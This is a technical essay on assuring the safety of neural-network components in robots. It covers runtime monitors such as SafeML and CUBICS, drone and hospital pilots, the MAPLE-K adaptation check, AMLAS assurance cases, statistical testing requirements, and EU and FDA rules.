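SafeML itself does not define how large a distance is too large. *Keep your Distance* proposes a systematic way to choose the threshold and uses power analysis, a statistical method for choosing sample sizes, to work out how many live images the monitor needs. A standard statistical test shows why the number matters. With n training images and m live ones, it raises a false alarm about 5% of the time if the threshold is

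$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

With 1,000 training images and 50 live ones, the threshold is 0.20, so a distance of 0.35 triggers an alarm. With only 10 live images, the threshold rises to 0.43, and the same distance does not trigger one. At ten images per second, collecting 50 takes five seconds, so the monitor can detect a gradual change such as dusk but cannot respond in time to avoid a pole.

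The test also assumes that images are independent, but consecutive frames are not. Fifty consecutive frames can therefore look very different from the training set as a whole, even in ordinary conditions. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still lists threshold tuning as a challenge for SafeML.

The distance does not establish whether the network's outputs are correct. A person who covers only a few pixels hardly affects a window's statistics, so the distance can stay small even if the network misses that person in every frame. One version of SafeML instead compares features from inside the network, which may be more relevant to its errors. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes this version and mentions the use of SafeML on drones that inspect the blades of offshore wind turbines.

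### What the drone experiments measured

Nikolaou and colleagues tested the combined system with simulations and field flights. In one scenario, a drone's battery overheated and its charge fell from 80% to 40% after 250 seconds. Without the SESAME software, the drone immediately returned to base for a battery swap, estimated to take 60 seconds. With the software, it finished the mission before its estimated probability of failure reached 0.9, the threshold for stopping, at about 510 seconds. Availability was about 91% with the software, compared with 80% without it.

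This result measures how much work the drone could do, although the paper presents it as a safety improvement. The drone that turned back took the more cautious option. If the estimates were accurate, nine out of ten drones would fail before reaching a limit of 0.9. One successful flight cannot show whether the estimates were far too pessimistic or the software accepted an enormous risk.

The other main result is about finding people. At high altitude, the uncertainty from SafeML and two other tools exceeded the 90% limit, so the drone descended. Uncertainty then fell to about 75%, and detection accuracy was 99.8%. The paper gives no accuracy for the higher altitude, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A simple rule to fly lower might have worked just as well. The uncertainty value is also not the probability of a mistake, since it was about 75% when accuracy was 99.8%.

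Another tool, SINADRA, helps the drone decide whether to scan an area again, which a fixed altitude would not do. It uses a Bayesian network, a model of how risk factors influence one another, to estimate how serious it would be to miss a person in the current area. The drone repeats the scan if the detector is uncertain and the risk is high, and otherwise moves on. Nikolaou and colleagues do not report how many people the repeat scans found.

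In a third scenario, an attacker sent false messages to a drone. The software detected the attack immediately, and another drone helped the targeted one land without GPS. This shows that the response can work, but one attack is not enough to estimate a detection rate.

### Hospital and inspection pilots

SESAME planned five use cases in healthcare, manufacturing, farming, and inspection and maintenance, according to KIOS's *SESAME project*. PAL Robotics' *SESAME* describes a team for the hospital pilot that included TIAGo robots and the mobile TIAGo Base. Each robot ran its own safety component, and a separate computer planned the robots' movements on a shared map.

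The aim was to demonstrate safe collaboration between robots and people. PAL Robotics does not report the number of hours, near misses or false alarms, nor does it report a comparison with the same robots without the safety software. CORDIS reports that the project's industrial evaluations found "significant improvements" for robotics engineers, but gives no figures. It lists infrastructure inspection among the sectors, without failure rates.

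These pilots are evidence that the software can run on real robots in realistic places. To measure a safety gain, researchers would have to count harmful or nearly harmful events with and without the monitors, which takes a long time if such events are rare. After 40 hours without such an event, the true rate could still be as high as one every 13 hours (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below one every 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without an event.

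### Checking an adaptation before carrying it out

Engineers plan the responses in an EDDI in advance. RoboSAPIENS, another European project, works on robots that change their own behaviour in situations nobody planned for. It builds on MAPE-K, an established loop in which software monitors the robot, analyses any change, plans an adaptation and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge. *Robotic safe adaptation in unprecedented situations* (Larsen, Ali and colleagues, 2024) adds a step called Legitimate between planning and execution, which makes the loop MAPLE-K.

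One example is the Danish Technological Institute's robot for taking laptops apart. If a screw won't come out, the software uses sensor readings and past cases to find the cause, then plans a change, such as a different tool or more force. The Legitimate step simulates the new plan, and the robot carries it out only if the simulation shows that the plan is safe and still does the job. The software stores the result for future use.

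The planner may be a neural network, so a separate check in simulation is sensible. However, the simulation may be wrong in the same way as the plan. If both assume that the screw is undamaged, the simulated tool will grip it, but the real one may slip. Engineers are also least likely to have tested the simulator for unexpected situations.

The assumptions behind an approved plan can be wrong, so Larsen and colleagues add a trustworthiness checker between the loop and the robot. It enforces basic safety rules on every command, including those for experiments. For example, a ship may have to sail in a zigzag so that the software can learn how the ship's handling has changed, and the checker should allow this only if there is enough clear water.

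An adaptation can also leave a monitor with outdated rules, such as a force limit meant for the old screwdriver. *DynSRV*, by Kristensen, Wright and colleagues, presents a language for monitors that can change their rules during operation without losing their internal state. The new rule also needs checking, because a faulty adaptation could otherwise weaken the monitor that is supposed to catch it.

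### Evidence for the Legitimate step

The work published so far supports parts of the loop:

| Work | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal checks on a laptop-maintenance robot | The software answers requests for an image, can reach its planning step and does not get stuck there | Whether the plan is safe |
| Detection of unfamiliar situations with a digital twin (a live simulation of the robot) | Monitoring and analysis | Whether the software rejects a bad plan |
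| Generated scenarios for mobile robots and ships | Ways to test the Plan and Legitimate steps | How a finished Legitimate step performs |
| Mutation analysis of image test suites | The quality of tests that could support the Legitimate step | The step itself |

The formal checks come from *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), and the digital twin comes from *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025), which evaluates the twin on two industrial robots. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) generates scenarios for a PAL Robotics robot that did not yet have the loop. The ship scenarios are the routes from *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels*, which also describes the loop as still under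 construction. The mutation analysis comes from the *UAMTERS* study by Lu and colleagues.

None of these works measures how many unsafe adaptations the Legitimate step stops or how many good ones it blocks. CORDIS's report on the first period of RoboSAPIENS describes notations and tools for building the loop, but no such measurement. The project plans to validate its platform on four laboratory-scale use cases between months 21 and 36, according to NTNU's *RoboSAPIENS platform integrating self-adaptation and trustworthiness into a reference architecture*.

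Engineers could test the Legitimate step directly by giving it 100 plans known to be unsafe and 100 known to be safe. If it rejected all the unsafe ones, the true miss rate for plans of that kind would probably be below 3%. The test needs the safe plans because a step that rejected everything would also get a perfect score on the unsafe ones.

### Estimating performance in the current situation

A monitor can also use what engineers know about the network's past performance in similar conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate record for each. After r correct outputs and s failures in a situation, the estimated probability of a correct output E and the uncertainty u are

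$$E = \frac{r + aW}{r + s + W} \qquad u = \frac{W}{r + s + W}$$

Here a is an initial guess, normally 0.5, and W is its weight, which is 2. With no data, E is 0.5 and u is 1.

The method also accepts probabilities for the current situation. If the software assigns an 80% probability to rain and 20% to dry weather, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. Combining the separate estimates according to how often each situation occurs gives an overall estimate for the component.

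Herd and colleagues first ran a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates. After 5,000 steps the estimates were close to the true rates, as one would expect because the simulation satisfied the method's assumptions. They then tested a YOLOv12 object detector on driving images from the BDD100K dataset. These are some of the results for detecting people:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | E | u |
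|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The detection rate in fog is much lower than the overall rate. With only 22 people, the 95% interval for the fog rate is about 8% to 45%, and it would be wider if several of them were in the same image. The low rate is still enough reason to slow the robot down in fog or collect more foggy images.

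The estimates depend on identifying the situation correctly. Herd and colleagues tested this by moving up to half of the clear-day results into other situations, and concluded that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and do not make the estimates overconfident. However, applying their formulas to fog suggests that the errors can cause overconfidence there. If only 1% of the clear-day cases (about 28 detections and 15 misses) were counted as fog at dawn or dusk, E would rise from 0.25 to 0.51. The uncertainty u would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, because every added case lowers u, even if it was assigned to the wrong situation.

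The experiments also assigned each case to a single situation, so they did not test the fractional counts. Like other methods that keep separate error rates for each condition, CUBICS needs data for every combination of conditions, and ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 combinations.

The driving images used with CUBICS had human labels, but a robot's data has no labels during operation, and a person the network misses does not appear in its output. Herd and colleagues suggest running the component in "shadow mode", where it processes real data without affecting the system, but someone, or another sensor, still has to find the people it missed.

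### Monitors that fail together with the network

Giving the monitor a different sensor also helps, because a monitor that uses the same camera as the network may fail for the same reason. Suppose the network and the monitor each miss 5% of obstacles. If their misses were independent, they would both miss the same obstacle in 0.25% of encounters. But if glare affects 10% of encounters, and each misses 41% of obstacles in glare and 1% otherwise, they both miss the obstacle in 1.7% of encounters. That is about seven times as often, although each still misses 5% overall.

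A laser scanner that missed 5% of obstacles regardless of glare would bring the joint rate back to 0.25%. The scanner can also check the network's output, for example by detecting whether a solid object is where the camera reports a person. But different sensors can share a weakness. A camera and a laser scanner may both miss a glass door, leaving a bumper that detects contact as the last protection.

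The search drones show how easily two functions can come to depend on the same kind of model. When one drone loses GPS, nearby drones locate it using cameras, a small YOLOv4 network and a method that estimates distance from a single image. The drones' person detector is also a small YOLOv4 network. Fog could therefore stop the drones from finding people and from helping one another land.

A simple fallback controller avoids learned components altogether. For a hospital robot, it could brake whenever a laser scanner detects an object within the stopping distance

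$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. At 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s², the distance is 0.8 m. At half the speed it is less than 0.3 m, so the robot should slow down near doorways where people may step out.

Engineers can check such a rule with ordinary verification and a few braking tests. The velocity filter for the suturing robot has a similar advantage because it limits the policy's commands without relying on the policy's uncertainty. However, a simple controller is often less capable, so it can stop a hospital trolley but cannot finish a stitch.

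In surgery and blood drawing, the fallback is usually a person, who has to be available when the alarm comes. The Aletta's supervisor may oversee three devices at once. If two raise an alarm at the same time, one patient has to wait, even if the other patient's alarm is false.

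## From results to a safety argument

An assurance case explains what each piece of evidence, such as a confusion matrix, a proof or a fallback controller, implies about the robot, in which conditions, and why the evidence is enough when combined. A regulator, hospital or plant owner can check this explanation for weak steps. Without it, the evidence does not show that the robot is safe.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

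An assurance case starts with a claim, such as "this robot is acceptably safe to inspect this plant". Nobody can test that claim directly, so *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with the claim that the robot meets a list of safety requirements. This replacement needs its own support, which the paper calls a side-claim. The list has to be complete, because a robot that meets every listed requirement can still be unsafe if a serious hazard is missing from the list.

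Engineers then divide each claim into smaller ones until a test result, a proof or a log can support each of them. The argument is the reasoning that connects the levels. This reasoning may involve splitting a claim into parts, making a vague term precise, or calculating one figure from others.

Many companies draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation, in which claims appear as "goals", reasoning as "strategies" and evidence as "solutions". The notation also attaches context and assumptions to the claims (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*). The context gives the conditions under which a claim applies, for example indoors on the day shift. An assumption is a statement that the argument uses without proving it. If an assumption is false, every claim that depends on it loses its support, even if the evidence is accurate.

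### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building the assurance case of one learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues set it out in full in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). The guidance mainly covers networks trained on labelled data before the robot goes into use. Each stage of the method produces documents and a template for part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians, counts 34 such pieces of evidence.

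| Stage | What the engineers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet | Identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 m away |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | Place a feature within 5 pixels of its true position |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect separate data for development, internal tests and verification | Include images from all times of day |
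| 4. Learning | Train several candidate networks, select one and record the reasons | Keep the simplest network that meets the requirements |
| 5. Verification | Check every requirement by testing, formal proof or both | Measure how much blur the network tolerates |
| 6. Deployment | Install the network, test the whole system and monitor the assumptions | Hand control to the driver when it gets too dark |

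Engineers often have to go back a stage. If verification shows that a network fails in bright sunlight, they may need more images taken in bright sun or a different requirement.

The first stage assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct. York has separate guidance for the system level, called SACE, which has eight stages and sits above AMLAS, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

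Hawkins and colleagues ask for data that is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They give the example of a network for detecting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from men. Its overall accuracy would be a poor measure of how well it worked for women. Labels need checking too. In an eye-image study they cite, a network's errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of by majority vote.

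Verification has to be independent of development. The developers must not see the verification data, because they might adjust the network to those particular images. The guidance also warns against proofs that nobody can relate to the real world. For example, a proof that a network tolerates changes of up to 0.06 in each pixel value does little to show how it will perform in rain.

One of the guidance's examples needs more care about whether errors are independent. A pedestrian detector has to be 80% accurate, and the car compensates for errors by following the majority result from several consecutive frames. With five frames, the majority would be right 94% of the time if errors were independent, but only 80% of the time if every error affected all five frames, for example because of the same shadow.

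AMLAS provides the structure of a safety argument but does not set the required failure rate. It also leaves engineers to develop some claims themselves, including that the test equipment represents the real robot and that a formal model represents the trained network. These claims are among the hardest to support, so the argument can be weak even when the documents are complete.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions by trying them, usually in a simulator. Because the network generates its own data, plans for training, testing and verification replace the fixed data sets, and the simulator has to meet the data requirements. For instance, to meet the accuracy requirement, simulated wheels must respond as real ones do.

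The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 0.6. Another requirement is that it "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1". This presumably allows collisions on at most 10% of missions, but it could also mean that only 10% of missions must be collision-free. A verification team needs to resolve such ambiguities before running any tests.

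### A small argument for an inspection robot

Suppose an engineer has to argue for the waypoint robot of Calinescu and colleagues, now inspecting the corridors of a plant. The controller waits whenever the network predicts a collision course. The top claim is that the robot completes at least 95% of legs between waypoints without a collision. Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumptions |
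|---|---|---|
| The network misses at most 10.4% of collision courses and recognises at least 77.2% of clear paths | Network tests on 49,000 cases | The cases resemble encounters in the plant |
| The controller always waits after a predicted collision course | Formal proof about the controller | The installed code matches the model, and the brakes work |
| With these error rates and this controller, at most 3.0% of legs end in a collision | Probabilistic model | Another agent is nearby 80% of the time, 25% of encounters are collision courses, and errors are independent |
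| The conditions in the plant still match these assumptions | Monitor log | The monitor's sensors work in those conditions |

The figures come from the tests and the Markov chain described earlier. The proof covers only the controller, and the network tests provide no evidence about the brakes. The probabilistic model combines the proof with the test results, but it adds assumptions that neither required.

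Calibration is missing from the table because this argument uses counted errors rather than the network's confidence scores. Calibration would matter if the controller treated a confidence of 0.9 as a 10% chance of error. Even a controller that waits after low-confidence outputs does not need calibrated scores if engineers have measured the error rates above and below the confidence threshold, as in DeepDECS. A mutation score, such as those from *UAMTERS*, would support a claim about how thorough the network tests are, but would not directly support one about collisions.

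The top claim allows collisions on up to 5% of legs and the model predicts at most 3.0%, which leaves some room for wrong assumptions. If another agent were always nearby, instead of 80% of the time, the collision probability would rise to 4.3%, and the claim would still hold. The claim would fail if more than about 37% of encounters were collision courses, instead of the assumed 25%. The engineer should therefore check the 25% figure more carefully than the 80% figure.

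Engineers can check the monitor log against the model's prediction that the robot waits after 31.5% of looks. If 37% of encounters were collision courses, this rate would rise to about 38%, and 1,000 independent looks would be enough to show the difference clearly. SESAME's executable dependability identities can run this kind of check on the robot itself.

The margin does not protect the argument if errors repeat, as they could with the parked trolley. The engineer would have to test parked obstacles separately, keep them out of the corridors, or add a brake that relies on a laser scanner. Each option adds a claim to the argument, and that claim needs its own evidence.

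### Weighting errors by expected use

The network tests in this argument treat all collision courses alike, although some kinds may be harder to recognise and more common in the plant. Dong and colleagues present a method that takes both into account. They estimate λ, the probability that the network misclassifies the next input, which is the weighted error G of Bensalem and colleagues. The weights come from the operational profile, which describes how likely each input is in actual use. To estimate λ, engineers divide the possible inputs into small cells and compute

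$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\, \lambda_i$$

where $Op_i$ is the probability that an input falls in cell i and $\lambda_i$ is the network's error rate inside that cell.

In an invented example, an underwater vehicle takes pictures in three kinds of water, each of which serves as one large cell:

| Water | Share of images | Error rate | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 1% | 0.80% |
| Murky | 15% | 5% | 0.75% |
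| Dark | 5% | 20% | 1.00% |

The total is 2.55%, while a plain average of the three error rates would be 8.7%. If the owner starts sending the vehicle into deeper water, so that 25% of the images are dark and 60% are clear, λ rises to 6.35% with the same network.

Real cells are much smaller. Dong and colleagues use the shortest distance between recorded inputs with different labels to make each cell small enough that all inputs in it should have the same correct label. To estimate $Op_i$, the software places a smooth bump on every recorded input and adds the bumps, so that cells near many recorded inputs get a high probability. To estimate $\lambda_i$, it draws random inputs from the cell and counts the model's mistakes.

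They tried the method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network classifies points in a square. With 62,500 cells, the weighted estimate was 0.49%, compared with 0.30% when all cells counted equally. The network made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also common.

The network's ordinary test error was 1.80%, almost four times the weighted estimate. If the test points came from the same operational profile, their error rate also estimates λ, so the gap needs an explanation. One possible cause is that the method labels cells without recorded data by a majority vote of the network's own predictions. A cell in which the network is wrong 90% of the time would then count as 90% right.

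The paper also gives an upper bound of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. That bound is correct only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.

Dong and colleagues list the method's assumptions openly, and several are hard to defend for a robot:

- The recorded data represent expected use. Training sets often do not, because engineers collect extra examples of rare classes.
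- A smallest distance between classes exists, and the recorded data are enough to estimate it.
- All inputs in a cell have the same correct label.
- The network does better than guessing in every cell, which is what justifies the majority vote.
- Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
- The estimates for different cells are independent.
- For large images, the choice of which cells to test is the main source of uncertainty.

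The definition of λ also treats successive inputs as independent, which is as doubtful for camera frames here as it is in conformal prediction.

### The underwater vehicle

The main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables, avoids obstacles and returns to a docking cage. A YOLOv3 network must recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage.

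Dong and colleagues first identified hazards using HAZOP, a method in which a team goes through the connections between components and asks what happens if a value is late, wrong or missing. A wrong value from the object detector could make the vehicle navigate erratically, come too close to a pipe or hit it. They then arranged these events in a fault tree, which shows how a misclassification could combine with other failures so that the vehicle no longer keeps a safe distance.

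Engineers can use such a tree to calculate how often the vehicle would come too close, given the component failure rates. They can also start with an acceptable rate for the vehicle and work out what the network has to achieve.

Each image consists of 196,608 numbers, so the researchers could not divide the space of all images into cells. Instead, they trained another network to compress each image into eight numbers and estimated the operational profile from those. They tested the detector on slightly altered versions of randomly chosen images and computed a weighted average of the error rates. The weights were fairly even, so the weighted and unweighted results were similar.

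Training the underwater vehicle's detector on images altered to mislead it lowered the vehicle's estimated error rate. On a physical ground robot that recognised traffic signs, detection accuracy (mAP) fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, possibly because of the same kind of training. A network's predictions can become more consistent across small changes to each image even as it gets more images wrong.

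The safety argument for the underwater vehicle lacks a target to compare these estimates with. Dong and colleagues describe several principles for setting one. Under British practice, the maker reduces a risk as far as is reasonably practicable. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the underwater vehicle, they suggest basing the target on the performance of human divers or remote operators, but they found too little data on that performance. Without a target, the fault tree cannot show whether the network is good enough.

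The estimate also covers only the object's class. The vehicle could recognise a pipe correctly, but judge it to be a metre farther away than it is and hit it. Dong and colleagues leave location, timing and tracking to future work.

### How many missions without a failure

Engineers could avoid most of these assumptions by running the finished robot many times and counting failures. If each mission fails with probability p and the missions are independent, the chance of n missions without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To claim at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%:

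$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Missions needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

At 20 minutes each, 30,000 missions take 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months for one robot working day and night. Ten robots with the same software could do it in six weeks. But 30,000 trips along the same empty corridor would provide much less evidence than the formula suggests, because they are not independent samples of the conditions the robot will meet.

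A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,400 missions. The robot's true failure rate also has to be much lower than the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. A robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000 has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 missions without a failure, and at 1 in 100,000 the chance is 74%.

Dividing the claim into one claim per component can reduce the amount of testing. Suppose a collision happens only if the network misses an obstacle and a separate laser brake also fails. If each fails at most once in 100 encounters and the failures are independent, both fail at most once in 10,000. About 300 failure-free tests of each component would support this, compared with about 30,000 tests of the whole system, though the combined confidence could be as low as 90%. The smaller number is enough only if the engineer can show that the failures are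 independent, and they may not be if, for instance, both components tend to miss glass doors.

### What retraining does to the record

A record of 30,000 missions applies only to the network that was running at the time. Retraining changes the weights, and the new network may fail on images that the old one handled correctly. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to repeat the deployment stage for every update.

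Some of the record may still be useful. Engineers can run the new network on the recorded images and compare its outputs with the old network's. Suppose the outputs are effectively the same throughout 29,400 missions and differ at some point in the other 600. The robot would have behaved as before in the 29,400, but we don't know how it would have behaved with the new network in the other 600, because a different output could have changed its path and everything it saw afterwards.

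If all 600 could have failed, the record no longer rules out a failure rate of 2%, which is 200 times the original limit. Simulating or repeating those 600 missions would narrow the gap. The comparison is also too favourable if the engineers retrained the network on the recorded images, since it will do better on images it has learned from.

If a team retrains a network after each failure and restarts the test from zero, each new attempt also gives it another chance to pass by luck. If every version has a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 missions, each has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 missions without a failure. With ten versions, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. An assurance case should therefore report the versions that failed as well as the one that passed.

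### Putting a number on confidence

Two arguments can have the same structure but deserve different amounts of trust. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, calculate a confidence score for parts of an argument and update it during operation. Their example is a simulated self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians while moving.

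Like SINADRA on the search drones, this approach uses a Bayesian network. The network takes its structure from a fault tree, and each event in the tree becomes a factor. Each factor has a table that gives the probability of each of its states, depending on the factors that influence it. Where several events must happen together, the table multiplies their probabilities.

The score covers evidence about the training data, the detector's robustness and the tests. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance measure the data by the share of samples that show relevant scenarios. This measure is crude, because a thousand images of the same pedestrian in the same place would get the highest possible value. Their robustness evidence includes the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout. When the car's sensors detect rain or darkness, the software enters this in the network and recalculates the score.

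A small invented example shows the calculation. An inspection robot's assurance case claims that its detector works in the current light. Confidence in this claim depends on whether the training data and the tests were adequate for that light. An expert fills in this table:

| Training data adequate | Tests adequate | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.99 |
| Yes | No | 0.80 |
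| No | Yes | 0.70 |
| No | No | 0.30 |

In daylight, the probability that the data are adequate is 0.95, and for the tests it is 0.90. If the two are independent, the confidence in the claim is

$$0.855 \times 0.99 + 0.095 \times 0.80 + 0.045 \times 0.70 + 0.005 \times 0.30 = 0.96$$

In the dark, the two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.66.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance accept that experts usually supply the first tables, which leaves the numbers open to the objection that they are made up. They reply that simulation or operational data can refine the tables. For example, if the expert's 0.30 has the weight of ten observations and the detector then works in only 4 of 40 simulated cases of that kind, the value falls to (3 + 4)/50 = 0.14.

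This reply works for things that engineers can count, such as detections in fog. Engineers can't use simulation to count how often "the tests were adequate", because that is a judgement about the evidence. Refinement from data can also go wrong. For example, two rules contradict each other in one set of operating limits that the researchers' software learned from simulations. For the same light and visibility, the rules place a car driving at 60 km/h in dry weather both inside and outside the operational design domain.

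Engineers can also check how much the expert's opinion matters. A more cautious expert might replace the last three values in the table with 0.60, 0.50 and 0.10. The confidence in daylight would then fall from 0.96 to 0.93, and in the dark from 0.66 to 0.50. If the robot stops whenever the confidence is below 0.9, both experts' tables lead to the same decision. With a threshold of 0.6, the robot would work in the dark under the first expert's table but stop under the more cautious one's.

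Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance show that the software can compute a score while the simulated car drives, but they do not compare the scores with how often the car detects pedestrians. Until someone does, a score of 0.96 should not count as a 4% chance of failure. The scores are more useful for showing which piece of evidence is weakest in the current conditions.

### What the rules require in late 2026

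Some industries already require this kind of argument. According to Paterson and colleagues, standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control include safety cases. The main EU laws for robots instead require a risk assessment and technical documentation, and an assurance case is one way to organise them.

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces an older directive and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess any safety component with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose weights are fixed after training, as they are in most perception networks.

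Medical robots come under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), which has no specific rules for neural networks. It requires software to perform repeatably and reliably. Manufacturers must verify and validate the software according to the state of the art, provide clinical evidence, and keep monitoring the device after it goes on sale.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for makers of high-risk systems, which include AI in many medical devices. Makers will have to manage risks, use representative data, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. The 2026 Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

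In the United States, FDA guidance shows what the agency expects in an application, though it is not binding. Its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, covers retraining. In such a plan, the maker describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. The plan fixes in advance which tests the new network has to pass, but it does not carry over the old network's test record. In a separate draft from January 2025, which covers AI-enabled devices more generally, the FDA asks for results on relevant patient groups.

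| Evidence | What the rules name | What they leave to the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Network tests | The AI Act requires tests against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance | The metrics, thresholds and number of tests |
| Calibration | The EU laws set no specific requirement for a network's confidence values | Whether to measure it |
| Formal proof | The EU laws do not require it for neural networks | Whether to use it and what to prove |
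| Probabilistic model | Robot standards use calculated failure rates for safety-related control hardware | How to include a network's errors |
| Monitor log | The AI Act requires automatic logs, and the Machinery Regulation requires records of certain safety-related decisions | The alarm signals and thresholds |
| Tests after retraining | The FDA's change plans include them | The proposed tests and pass marks |

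The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025. Surgical robots have their own standard, IEC 80601-2-77. Makers of industrial robots commonly use the performance levels in ISO 13849-1 to rate the reliability of safety functions such as an emergency stop. Level d, for example, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a failure. For conventional hardware, engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of switches, relays and processors. A neural network has no comparable failure rates, since its errors depend on what the camera sees. A maker can avoid the problem by relying on a certified laser scanner and a conventional controller for the emergency stop and using the network only for tasks in which a mistake cannot disable the stop.
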